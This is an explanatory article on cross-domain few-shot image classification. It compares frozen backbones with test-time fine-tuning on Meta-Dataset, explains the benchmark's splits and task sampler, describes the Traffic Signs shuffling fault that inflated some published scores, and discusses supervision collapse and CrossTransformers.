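# Cross-domain few-shot image classification: frozen features and test-time fine-tuning on Meta-Dataset

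## What are frozen transfer and test-time fine-tuning?

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into classes that have only a few labelled examples each. An ordinary classifier trains on hundreds or thousands of images of each class it will later recognize, whereas a few-shot classifier must use those few examples to learn classes that were absent from its training. The problem arises when images or expert labels are scarce, as with rare species or unusual medical conditions.

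Training a network from scratch on so few images works badly. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) compared this with training the network on other images first, using eight small-image datasets. Training first on other classes of the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points, and training first on a different dataset raised it by 23.75. So nearly every method starts from a network that has already learned from other images. Researchers disagree about what to do with that network when it is given new classes. Frozen transfer leaves it unchanged, while test-time fine-tuning trains it further on the few new images.

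### The format of a task

Suppose a program must tell apart five kinds of road sign (stop, no entry, give way, priority road and a 30 km/h limit) and has five labelled photographs of each. These 25 photographs are the *support set*. The program then labels other photographs of the same five kinds of sign, called the *query set*, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. A support set and its query set form one *task*, which many papers call an episode. A task's *way* is its number of classes and its *shot* is the number of support images per class, so this is a 5-way 5-shot task. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

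A single task gives a noisy measurement, so researchers average over many. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) average results across 600 tasks per dataset in *Meta-Dataset*, a benchmark built from ten image datasets. One of the ten contains 50,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes and could supply a task much like this one. Real Meta-Dataset tasks are less uniform, because the number of classes varies between tasks and some classes get more support images than others.

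The network has two parts. The *backbone* turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for images of similar things. The *head* uses that vector to choose among the task's classes. A new task always needs a new head, because the old one has outputs only for the old classes. The open question is whether it also needs a new backbone.

### Two ways to train a backbone

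The simplest way to get a backbone is supervised pre-training. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a backbone and a linear classifier together on classes with many labelled images, then discarded the classifier and kept the backbone. The hope is that features that separate the old classes will also separate new ones.

Pre-training does not always need class labels. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared several backbones pre-trained without them. DINO learns to give consistent outputs for a large crop and several small crops of the same image, BEiT learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Papers usually call these methods self-supervised learning, though CLIP relies on text that people wrote.

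The other route, *meta-training*, rehearses the test. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, built it on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Each round runs as follows:

1. Pick a few classes at random from the training data.
2. Draw a small support set and a separate query set from them.
3. Classify the query images using only the support set.
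4. Measure the error on the query images and adjust the backbone's weights to reduce it.

The next round uses different classes, so a fixed set of answers can't help. The backbone has to produce features that make a small support set enough to tell the new classes apart. Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 to 60,000 such rounds for the meta-trained methods in their comparison.

The two routes are easy to combine. Hu and colleagues pre-train first, then meta-train, then optionally fine-tune on each new task. The benefit of meta-training is less clear than its popularity suggests. Triantafillou and colleagues took several meta-trained methods and replaced their backbones with ones from ordinary supervised training, keeping the test-time procedure the same. Meta-training usually helped a little when the models were trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When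 they were trained on many datasets at once, the benefit often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes made results worse.

In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) paired 25 trained networks with eight kinds of test-time procedure and found that, within the margin of error, the procedures ranked the same whichever network they started from. If that holds generally, researchers can study test-time procedures more or less separately from the choice of network.

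### The nearest-centroid rule

The simplest widely used head needs no training at all. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the support features of each class and assign a query image to the class with the closest average. Write $f(x)$ for the feature vector of image $x$, and $S_k$ for the support images of class $k$. The centroid of the class is

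$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

and the probability that a query image $x$ belongs to class $k$ is

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2)}$$

Real feature vectors have dozens to thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the backbone maps the five stop-sign photographs to (3, 0), (5, 0), (3, 2), (5, 2) and (4, 1). The first coordinates add up to 20 and the second to 5, so dividing by five gives the centroid (4, 1). The same calculation for the other signs gives the centroids in the table. The backbone then maps a query photograph to (4, 2).

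| Class | Centroid | Squared distance to (4, 2) | exp(−squared distance) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (4, 1) | 0² + 1² = 1 | 0.3679 | 73.1% |
| No entry | (3, 3) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0.1353 | 26.9% |
| 30 km/h limit | (1, 1) | 3² + 1² = 10 | 0.00005 | about 0 |
| Priority road | (6, 5) | 2² + 3² = 13 | 0.000002 | about 0 |
| Give way | (0, 4) | 4² + 2² = 20 | 0.000000002 | about 0 |

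The rule answers "stop", with "no entry" as the only serious rival.

Snell and colleagues also point out that this classifier is linear. When the squared distance is expanded, one term is the same for every class. Dropping that term and negating the rest gives the score $2c_k \cdot f(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$. For the query above, "stop" scores 36 − 17 = 19 and "no entry" scores 36 − 18 = 18, the same gap of one as in the table. The boundary between any two classes is therefore a straight line (a flat surface, in more dimensions). If the backbone scatters stop signs and no-entry signs through the same region of the plane, no such line can separate them.

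### Keeping the backbone or changing it

*Frozen transfer* means solving the task with the backbone's weights unchanged. The head can be the nearest-centroid rule, a nearest-neighbour lookup, or a linear classifier fitted to the support features by gradient descent. In every case the query photograph's features stay at (4, 2), and the head can only change the class boundaries around them.

*Test-time fine-tuning* adapts the backbone to each task. It starts from the trained weights $\theta$ and takes some gradient descent steps to reduce the classification error on the support set, which produces new weights $\theta'$. The adapted backbone then computes new features for the support and query images. The next task starts again from $\theta$. The update may change all the weights or only some of them, or it may train small added modules called adapters while the original weights stay fixed.

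Papers use the word "fine-tuning" inconsistently. In their "fine-tuning stage", Chen and colleagues fix the backbone and train only a new classifier, which is frozen transfer as defined here. The "Finetune" baseline of Triantafillou and colleagues trains a new output layer and optionally updates the backbone. A result labeled "fine-tuning" may therefore come from a model whose features were not changed.

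One reason to freeze the network is the risk of overfitting. An 18-layer residual network, a common backbone in this research, has roughly eleven million weights, while the road-sign task offers only 25 labelled images. A network that flexible can classify all 25 correctly by relying on irrelevant details, such as trees behind the stop signs, and then fail on the query set. Snell and colleagues assumed in 2017 that re-training on the new images "would severely overfit". Freezing also takes little compute, and it often worked well enough on the older benchmarks. *Announcing Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou and Dumoulin, 2020) explains that the test classes of mini-ImageNet, a popular 100-class subset of ImageNet, look so much like its training classes that a model can do well just by reusing its features.

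But the evidence that fine-tuning overfits was mixed from the start. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary classifier's features on the support set and reported massive overfitting with occasional gains. On 5-way mini-ImageNet tasks with nearest-neighbour matching, accuracy fell from 36.6% to 36.2% with one image per class but rose from 46.0% to 52.2% with five. A 2023 comparison by Luo and colleagues contradicted the common belief, finding that plain fine-tuning of the whole network was the best test-time procedure overall, even with one image per class, although it was very slow.

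The case for fine-tuning is that a fixed backbone can extract only the kinds of features it learned in training. A network trained on photographs of animals and furniture may have learned little that distinguishes a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80. If its features barely capture that difference, a better head won't help. Hu and colleagues describe the literature as divided on whether a fixed representation is enough, and they favour fine-tuning for tasks from unfamiliar domains.

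### Domain shift

"Unfamiliar" needs a definition. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition*, define a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution $P(X)$ over them, which for images amounts to a statement of which pictures are likely to turn up. *Domain shift*, as used here, means that the new task's images come from a different distribution than the backbone's training images:

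$$P_{\text{source}}(X) \neq P_{\text{target}}(X)$$

*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion* (2020) gives the move from ImageNet photographs to greyscale X-rays as a typical domain shift. Xu and colleagues sort such shifts by cause. The new classes may be finer subdivisions of the old, the images may be drawings or paintings instead of photographs, or they may come from a different kind of imaging device. They consider a change of device the hardest.

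Every few-shot task has new classes, and a cross-domain task also has a new kind of image. The distinction isn't sharp, because changing the classes also changes which images are likely. In practice, researchers mostly treat each dataset as a domain, so new classes from a dataset used in training count as in-domain, and classes from a dataset not used in training count as out-of-domain.

Low accuracy alone does not prove a domain shift. Vinyals and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet without 118 of its classes, then tested its features on those classes. Accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks was 87.6% when the 118 classes were chosen at random, but 59.8% when they were all the dog classes. Both sets of test images came from ImageNet, but dog breeds are hard to tell apart and the classifier had not been trained to distinguish them.

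Galan-Cuenca and colleagues give the most direct recent evidence that domain shift changes the value of fine-tuning. They tested each network with and without fine-tuning on the support set. After out-of-domain pre-training, fine-tuning added 7.69 points on average, rising from 3.80 at one shot to 10.15 at ten. After in-domain pre-training, it added only 1.37 points on average, and at one shot it lowered performance by 0.45 points. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly corrects a mismatch between the pre-training images and the new ones. The experiments used 40-by-40-pixel images and network designs from 2016 to 2018, so the pattern is more likely than the exact figures to carry over to large modern backbones.

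### Adapting without labels

A related line of research, *test-time adaptation*, also updates a network after deployment, but on unlabelled images. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) turns a single test image into a self-supervised task and updates the network on it before predicting. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) adjust under 1% of a network's parameters to make its predictions on incoming images more confident. A 2026 survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, covers methods that keep updating the network as conditions change, using training signals that the model generates itself.

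These methods usually assume that the classes stay the same while their appearance changes. For example, a driving system trained in clear weather already has an output for "car" when it has to find cars in fog, so making its predictions more confident is at least a meaningful goal. In a few-shot task, the network has no output for a new class, such as a stop sign, until it receives the support set, so there are no predictions for that class to make more confident.

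A network that adapts without labels can become more confident in its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. Test-time fine-tuning has correct labels, but it is risky because there are so few of them.

Unlabelled query images can still affect few-shot predictions through normalisation layers. In some networks, these layers rescale features using averages over the batch of images being processed. If that batch is the query set, each prediction depends on the other query images. Luo and colleagues marked the networks in their comparison that work this way, because the practice gives fine-tuning an unfairly high score.

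## How does Meta-Dataset separate in-domain from out-of-domain generalisation?

Meta-Dataset separates in-domain from out-of-domain generalisation by controlling which datasets a network trains on. When Triantafillou and colleagues built it, most few-shot researchers tested on mini-ImageNet or Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of those benchmarks takes its training and test classes from a single dataset, whereas Meta-Dataset also includes test classes from datasets not used in training.

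Meta-Dataset separates in-domain from out-of-domain generalisation only roughly. Which datasets count as out-of-domain depends on the training data, and the datasets differ in many ways besides their distance from the training data.

### The ten datasets and their class splits

All ten datasets existed before the benchmark. The class counts below come from the code repository that Triantafillou and colleagues maintain.

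| Dataset | Images | Training classes | Validation classes | Test classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs of objects and animals | 712 | 158 | 130 |
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters from 50 alphabets | 883 | 81 | 659 |
| Aircraft | Photographs of aircraft models | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Birds | Photographs of bird species | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Textures | Photographs of textures | 33 | 7 | 7 |
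| Quick Draw | Black-and-white drawings by players of an online game | 241 | 52 | 52 |
| Fungi | Photographs of wild mushrooms | 994 | 200 | 200 |
| VGG Flower | Photographs of flowers | 71 | 15 | 16 |
| Traffic Signs | Photographs of German road signs | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| MSCOCO | Objects cropped from Flickr photographs | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A network learns from the training classes. Researchers use the validation classes to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they report accuracy on the test classes. No class belongs to more than one group.

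ImageNet's split follows its hierarchy of concepts, in which "carnivore" and "device" each cover many classes. Every class under "carnivore" goes to validation and every class under "device" goes to testing, so the 712 training classes include no devices. This is stricter than a random split and similar to the experiment in which Vinyals and colleagues held out all the dog classes. Omniglot's split also keeps related classes together, with 25 alphabets for training, 5 for validation and 20 for testing.

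Triantafillou and colleagues reserve Traffic Signs and MSCOCO for evaluation, so neither has training classes. However, MSCOCO has 40 validation classes, so a researcher could still tune a method on MSCOCO images without training on them. The original experiments avoided this by choosing every setting on ImageNet's validation classes alone.

### Two training conditions

Under *ImageNet-only training*, the network trains on the 712 ImageNet training classes, so ImageNet is in-domain and the other nine datasets are out-of-domain. Under *multi-domain training*, it trains on all 3,144 training classes from eight datasets. Those eight are then in-domain, and only Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, which have no training classes, are out-of-domain. The test classes are the same in both conditions.

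Out-of-domain averages from the two conditions therefore can't be compared directly, because the ImageNet-only average covers nine datasets and the multi-domain average covers two. Proto-MAML, for example, is a meta-trained method that starts from the nearest-centroid rule and then fine-tunes on the support set. In the 2019 results, its average accuracy on Traffic Signs and MSCOCO, the two datasets that are out-of-domain in both conditions, is 46.3% after ImageNet-only training and 47.1% after multi-domain training, so the extra data helped by 0.8 points. Its ImageNet-only average over all nine datasets is 58.4%, and comparing that with 47.1% would wrongly suggest a drop of 11 points.

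It is more informative to follow one dataset from one condition to the other, because the test tasks then stay the same. These are the results for a prototypical network, which keeps its backbone frozen at test time and uses the nearest-centroid rule:

| Dataset | ImageNet-only training | Multi-domain training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 60.0 | 79.6 | +19.6 |
| Aircraft | 53.1 | 71.1 | +18.0 |
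| Quick Draw | 49.0 | 64.9 | +15.9 |
| VGG Flower | 85.3 | 86.9 | +1.6 |
| Fungi | 39.7 | 40.3 | +0.6 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 65.2 | −1.4 |
| Birds | 68.8 | 67.0 | −1.8 |

Adding classes from the other seven datasets to the ImageNet training data made all seven in-domain, but accuracy improved much on only three. On the other four, training on ImageNet alone worked about as well. The comparison is imperfect because a network trained on eight datasets also trains less on each. Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 50.5% to 44.5%.

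### Later versions

Multi-domain training leaves only two out-of-domain datasets. In *Selecting Relevant Features from a Multi-domain Representation for Few-shot Classification*, Dvornik, Schmid and Mairal (2020) followed an earlier method in adding three more test-only datasets. These are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With these additions, twelve datasets are out-of-domain under ImageNet-only training and five under multi-domain training.

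The larger set also makes it easy to compare averages that cover different datasets. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (Li, Liu and Bilen, 2021) reports an "Average Unseen" accuracy for a method that trains small adapters on each support set. With an 18-layer residual network, it is 71.9% after ImageNet-only training and 78.1% after multi-domain training. The first average covers the nine original out-of-domain datasets, although the accompanying text says twelve, and the second covers five. On the same five datasets, the averages are 77.6% and 78.1%, so nearly all of the six-point difference comes from averaging different datasets rather than from more varied training data.

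*Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021) introduced a second revision, MD-v2, when it merged Meta-Dataset with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of 19 image classification tasks from transfer learning research. MD-v2 uses ImageNet only for training, because most publicly available ImageNet networks have trained on all 1,000 classes, including the 130 that Meta-Dataset reserves for testing. It also drops VGG Flower, because the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark already tests on those images.

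The eight test datasets that remain in MD-v2 are all out-of-domain for a network trained only on ImageNet, so the benchmark no longer provides an in-domain score for comparison. The rules also allow training on any other dataset whose images don't overlap with the test images. If a network is trained on hundreds of millions of web photographs, its training data may include many road signs, in which case the label "out-of-domain" means much less.

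### How the sampler builds a task

Meta-Dataset varies the size of its tasks in the hope of coming closer to real problems. Every task uses classes from a single dataset, so a network never has to tell a road sign from a mushroom. The sampler works as follows:

1. **Choose the classes.** The sampler draws the way at random between 5 and 50, or between 5 and the number of available classes if there are fewer than 50. It then picks that many classes at random.
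2. **Set the query size.** Every class gets the same number of query images, at most 10.
3. **Set the total support size.** This varies at random from task to task, up to 500 images.
4. **Divide the support images among the classes.** Classes with more images in the dataset tend to get more, with some random variation.

ImageNet and Omniglot have their own rules for the first step. For ImageNet, the sampler picks a concept that covers between 5 and 392 classes. It uses all of those classes if there are 50 or fewer, and otherwise a random 50. The narrower the concept, the more closely related the classes in the task. For Omniglot, the sampler picks one alphabet and draws all the characters from it.

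The other steps have exact formulas. Write $n_c$ for the number of images that class $c$ has in the dataset and $N$ for the way. The number of query images per class is

$$q = \min\left\{10,\ \min_c \lfloor n_c/2 \rfloor\right\}$$

The inner minimum ensures that even the smallest class keeps about half its images for the support set. The target for the total number of support images is

$$M = \min\left\{500,\ \sum_c \lceil \beta \min\{100,\ n_c - q\} \rceil\right\}$$

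where $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once per task. A small $\beta$ gives a small support set even when the dataset has plenty of images. The share of class $c$ is

$$R_c = \frac{e^{\alpha_c}\, n_c}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}\, n_j}$$

where each $\alpha_c$ is a random number between $\log 0.5$ and $\log 2$. The factor $e^{\alpha_c}$ therefore lies between one half and two. Finally, the shot of class $c$ is

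$$k_c = \min\left\{\lfloor R_c (M - N) \rfloor + 1,\ n_c - q\right\}$$

The added 1 guarantees that every class has at least one support image.

Suppose the sampler draws a 5-way Traffic Signs task with the same five signs as in the earlier example. The image counts in the table are illustrative round numbers. Every class has far more than 20 images, so each contributes $q = 10$ images to the query set, for a total of 50. If $\beta = 0.4$, each class adds 0.4 × 100 = 40 to the support set size, so $M = 200$. Each class gets one support image, and the other 195 are divided using the formula.

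| Sign | Images in dataset | Random factor | Product | Share | Support images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 800 | 1.5 | 1,200 | 13.6% | 27 |
| No entry | 1,100 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Give way | 2,200 | 0.5 | 1,100 | 12.5% | 25 |
| Priority road | 2,100 | 1.0 | 2,100 | 23.9% | 47 |
| 30 km/h limit | 2,200 | 1.5 | 3,300 | 37.5% | 74 |

For the stop sign, 13.6% of 195 is 26.6, which rounds down to 26, and adding the guaranteed image gives 27. Because of the rounding, the support set has 198 images instead of 200. The give way and 30 km/h limit signs are equally common in the dataset, but one gets three times as many support images as the other.

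This task is small for Traffic Signs, where tasks have 24 classes on average. With 24 classes, any $\beta$ above 0.2 brings the number of support images up to the limit of 500. Averaged over every possible way and $\beta$, the formulas predict about 418 support images per task, as long as each class has at least 110 images. Luo and colleagues measured a mean of 421.2, compared with 5 or 25 in a mini-ImageNet task.

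So "few-shot" on this benchmark often means 15 or 20 images per class, which gives fine-tuning much more data to learn from. Luo and colleagues think this and the larger domain shift explain why methods that adapt the backbone do well on Meta-Dataset but have no clear advantage on mini-ImageNet. Because Meta-Dataset changes both at once, its standard averages can't show how much each contributes, and Luo and colleagues recommend also reporting results at fixed ways and shots.

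The sampler also makes it hard to compare accuracy between datasets. Textures has only seven test classes, so its tasks have five to seven classes each, and random guessing is right about 17% of the time. Traffic Signs tasks can have up to 43 classes, and guessing is right about 6% of the time. A lower score on Traffic Signs is therefore partly due to the larger number of classes.

### Average accuracy and average rank

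Triantafillou and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval with each 600-task average. Their "Finetune" baseline, trained only on ImageNet, scores 66.79 ± 1.31 on Traffic Signs, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points in accuracy across individual tasks. Differences of three or four points between averages are still usually real.

Meta-Dataset compares methods across all ten datasets by their *average rank*. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two methods, they share the average of their ranks, so two methods tied for first both get 1.5. A method's overall score is the mean of its ten ranks, and lower is better.

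Averaging ranks keeps datasets with large differences in accuracy from dominating the comparison, but it also hides the size of those differences, which is a drawback for anyone interested in domain shift. In the ImageNet-only results, Finetune leads the next method by 15.9 points on Traffic Signs and Proto-MAML leads by 2.6 points on Quick Draw, yet each lead is worth one rank. Proto-MAML comes first overall with an average rank of 1.85, and Finetune comes third with 2.9 despite its large lead on Traffic Signs.

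A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are compared. On the later leaderboard, the same Finetune accuracies give an average rank of 9.45 because the table has grown from 7 methods to 15. Accuracy on each dataset shows the effect of fine-tuning better than rank does.

### How far away is an out-of-domain dataset?

The labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" indicate whether a dataset was used in training, not how much it differs from the training data. Even in-domain tasks differ somewhat from the training data. ImageNet's test tasks, for example, contain only devices, and the network was not trained on any devices.

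Luo and colleagues quantify the shift for each dataset, using a measure based on how much the importance of individual features deviates when the tasks change. ImageNet and mini-ImageNet have the lowest values, so the values are best read as distances from ImageNet-like training.

| Dataset | Measured shift | Status under multi-domain training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.054 | In-domain |
| Fungi | 0.080 | In-domain |
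| MSCOCO | 0.083 | Out-of-domain |
| VGG Flower | 0.096 | In-domain |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | In-domain |
| Textures | 0.100 | In-domain |
| Quick Draw | 0.106 | In-domain |
| Omniglot | 0.116 | In-domain |
| Birds | 0.117 | In-domain |
| Traffic Signs | 0.150 | Out-of-domain |

An average over the two reserved datasets combines a far case with a near one. Traffic Signs has the largest shift from ImageNet of the ten datasets, while MSCOCO is closer to ImageNet than six of the eight training datasets are, as expected for a dataset that also consists of photographs of objects. Even Traffic Signs isn't extreme compared with other benchmarks, where the same measure gives 0.186 for chest X-rays and 0.205 for images of skin lesions.

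The measure puts Birds marginally further away than handwritten characters, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Adding the training classes of Omniglot and the other datasets raised Omniglot accuracy by almost 20 points, but Birds accuracy fell slightly. Telling bird species apart may depend on an unusual selection of features that ImageNet training provides, while reading characters may need features that it doesn't. The measure might give similar values in both cases.

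How far an out-of-domain dataset is from the training data also depends on which datasets were used for training. Li and colleagues tested ordinary supervised networks before adding any adapters. Accuracy on MNIST, which was out-of-domain in both cases, was 78.1% after ImageNet-only training and 94.4% after multi-domain training. It probably rose because multi-domain training includes Omniglot, whose handwritten characters resemble handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, which is closer to ImageNet, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

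Some methods use the in-domain or out-of-domain label to choose their settings. Li and colleagues train their adapters with a learning rate of 0.05 on the eight datasets seen in multi-domain training and 0.5 on the other five, which builds in a hint about which tasks need a large change. Someone with a new set of images would have to choose a learning rate without the benchmark's help, and MSCOCO shows that a dataset's absence from the training data is an unreliable guide to how much change is needed.

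### The shuffling fault

Traffic Signs is the most important dataset for deciding whether to fine-tune, but its published scores are the least reliable. The benchmark's maintainers explain why in *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*, a GitHub notice from 2020 or earlier.

The road-sign photographs are video frames, stored in runs of 30 successive frames of the same physical sign. Meta-Dataset's code can shuffle each class's images before drawing from them, but it did not do so by default, and the introductory notebook left that setting out. Researchers who copied the notebook's example therefore got images in their stored order. If a class needed 15 support images and 10 query images, all 25 could be frames of one stop sign. The network then only had to match almost identical pictures, which inflated its score.

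Code that used the benchmark's own training loop was not affected, because that loop sets the shuffling itself. The maintainers corrected the notebook and changed the conversion program so that it shuffles the road sign images once when it prepares the data. Copies of the dataset converted before this change kept the old order.

Two methods show how large the error could be. SUR, by Dvornik and colleagues, selects among the features of several frozen backbones. URT, introduced by Liu, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *A Universal Representation Transformer Layer for Few-Shot Image Classification*, learns how to combine such features. Their published accuracies on Traffic Signs after multi-domain training fall into two groups:

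| Where the score appears | SUR | URT |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 70.4 | 69.4 |
| Benchmark leaderboard | 53.4 | 51.1 |
| Li and colleagues, main results | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| Li and colleagues, repeated evaluation | 49.8 | 50.1 |

The fault almost certainly caused the gap. Triantafillou and colleagues, who keep the leaderboard, ask anyone affected to test again on shuffled Traffic Signs images. URT's scores there match the original paper on the other nine datasets, but its Traffic Signs score is 18.3 points lower. A general change to the method or the network would have changed other scores too. None of these sources states outright that the scores of about 70% came from unshuffled images, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits.

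Li and colleagues switched on the shuffling setting and ran the methods again, and the results barely changed. According to a footnote in their appendix, they had prepared their data with the corrected conversion program, so the images were already shuffled the first time. Both of their rows in the table are therefore free of the fault, and the similar results do not show that the fault was harmless.

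The error was large enough to reverse a conclusion. After multi-domain training, the Finetune baseline, which ran on the benchmark's own code, scores 66.7% on Traffic Signs. SUR, which chooses among frozen features, scores 3.7 points higher than this baseline in the faulty results but 13.3 points lower on the leaderboard.

Other software may still have the same problem. In a GitHub discussion, one user suspected that an independent program for reading the benchmark's data had the fault, because it gave higher scores than the official program on Traffic Signs and a couple of other datasets. The independent program's developer had found another discrepancy, in how the two programs shrink images. Turning on anti-aliasing, which smooths an image as it shrinks, raised one method's ImageNet accuracy from 52.7% to 59.7%. Seven points is more than the gap between many competing methods, so comparisons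 are safest when one team runs every method on the same data with the same code.

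## Why do frozen features work less well on unfamiliar domains?

A frozen backbone can fail on unfamiliar images for three main reasons. It may discard information that the new task requires, or it may keep that information but give it too little weight. Or its features may be good enough, but the nearest-centroid rule classifies them incorrectly. There is evidence for each cause, and they often occur together.

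The remedy depends on the cause. A better head can help when the current one uses the features poorly, and rescaling the features can help when they are weighted badly, but no head can recover information that the backbone has discarded.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a frozen backbone does badly at telling 30 km/h signs from 80 km/h signs.

| Possible cause | What would be happening | Evidence that would point to it |
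|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Both signs get nearly the same feature vector | A classifier trained on the frozen features still does badly with plenty of labelled images |
| Wrong weighting | Small entries in the vector separate the signs, while large entries reflect the background | Accuracy rises after rescaling the entries |
| Misleading distance rule | The entries separate the signs, but distance to the centroid is a poor way to combine them | A different head does better with the same features and support images |

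Any of the three explanations could account for a low score on an ordinary few-shot task, so the most informative experiments change only one part of the system.

### Supervision collapse

Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) argue in *CrossTransformers* that training on class labels makes a backbone discard any detail that does not help distinguish the training classes, which they call *supervision collapse*. For example, ImageNet puts all commercial aircraft in one class, so a network can do well in training without representing the differences between airliners that it needs for the Aircraft dataset.

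The first evidence that the features discard detail is a gap in accuracy. A prototypical network scored 46.4% on tasks from ImageNet's validation classes, which it had not trained on. An ordinary classifier trained on those classes scored 84.2% on similar tasks. Discarded detail can explain only part of this gap, because the classifier had learned from about a thousand labelled images per class, while the prototypical network had only a small support set.

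The second piece of evidence comes from nearest neighbours. Doersch and colleagues took 1,000 images from ImageNet's test classes and, for each one, found the nine images with the most similar features in a pool of 130 images from each training and test class. Only about 5% of the neighbours came from the correct class. One picture of a screw had several pictures of buckeyes (a kind of nut) among its neighbours, some showing a single nut and one showing a pile. More than half of the 1,000 images had at least two neighbours from the same wrong training class.

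These results fit supervision collapse, but they don't prove that the information is missing from the features. A neighbour search relies on distances between feature vectors, so it would also go wrong if the useful entries were present but too small to affect those distances much. Some information clearly remains, because the search does better than random choice, which would find the correct class only about 0.1% of the time. Doersch and colleagues had to change the network's normalisation and training tasks to make its features comparable across tasks, so the statistics describe a modified prototypical network.

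Experiments that change the training give stronger evidence. Doersch and colleagues converted half of the training tasks into self-supervised ones, based on the SimCLR method. In a converted task, every support image is its own class. The query images are copies of the support images with altered cropping and colours, and the network has to match each copy to its original. Two photographs of screws now belong to different classes, so the network has to represent more than the category "screw".

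After this change, 48.8% of the test images had at least one neighbour from the correct class, up from 34.1%. Accuracy also rose on most datasets, although the network still trained only on ImageNet. Omniglot gained the most, from 49.9% to 68.5%, and Traffic Signs rose from 54.4% to 58.1%. Fungi fell slightly, from 42.2% to 40.7%.

In a control experiment, the network trained on similarly altered images with their ordinary class labels, and accuracy fell on nine of the ten datasets. The benefit therefore came from having to tell individual images apart, not from the altered images themselves.

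More recent work suggests that a backbone can also keep too much variation within a class. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied a setting in the training loss that controls how tightly each class clusters. Few-shot accuracy across five datasets was highest with moderate variation within classes.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared features from a network's encoder with features from a projector placed after it. The projector's features clustered more tightly and gave fewer errors on the training classes (12.6% against 15.5% for the encoder's). On eight other datasets, however, their average error was 66.4%, against 41.9% for the encoder's. Depth is a confounding factor, since the projector comes later in the network. Tight clustering also doesn't fully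 explain the difference in transfer. In a second version of the network, the encoder's features were even more spread out, yet their average error on the other datasets was 57.4%.

Information missing from the final features may still exist earlier in the network. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found that the more severely they corrupted the test images, the more the best internal features outperformed the final ones.

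### Comparing images part by part

Doersch and colleagues also changed how the network compares images. An ordinary prototypical network averages its features over the whole image, which loses their positions. Their *CrossTransformer* keeps a 14-by-14 grid of feature vectors and compares matching parts. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Take one position in the query image and measure its similarity to every position in every support image of the class.
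2. Turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. Use the weights to average the support features, which gives a prototype for that one position.
4. Measure the squared distance between this prototype and the query's own features at that position.
5. Repeat for every position and average the distances.

Write $v_{jm}$ for the features at position $m$ of support image $j$, $w_p$ for the query's features at position $p$, and $a_{jmp}$ for the weights. With $P$ positions in the grid, the prototype and the distance to the class are

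$$t_p = \sum_{j,m} a_{jmp}\, v_{jm}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \lVert t_p - w_p \rVert^2$$

The network chooses the class with the smallest distance. It can now compare the digits on one speed-limit sign with the digits on another, even if the signs are in different parts of their photographs.

These are the results after ImageNet-only training. The last column adds stronger alterations to the ordinary training images, including random reductions in resolution.

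| Dataset | Prototypical network | CrossTransformer | With self-supervised tasks | With stronger alterations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Omniglot | 57.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Aircraft | 51.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| Birds | 71.7 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| Textures | 69.7 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| Quick Draw | 53.8 | 65.7 | 68.8 | 72.7 |
| Fungi | 42.1 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
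| VGG Flower | 87.3 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Traffic Signs | 47.5 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 82.7 |
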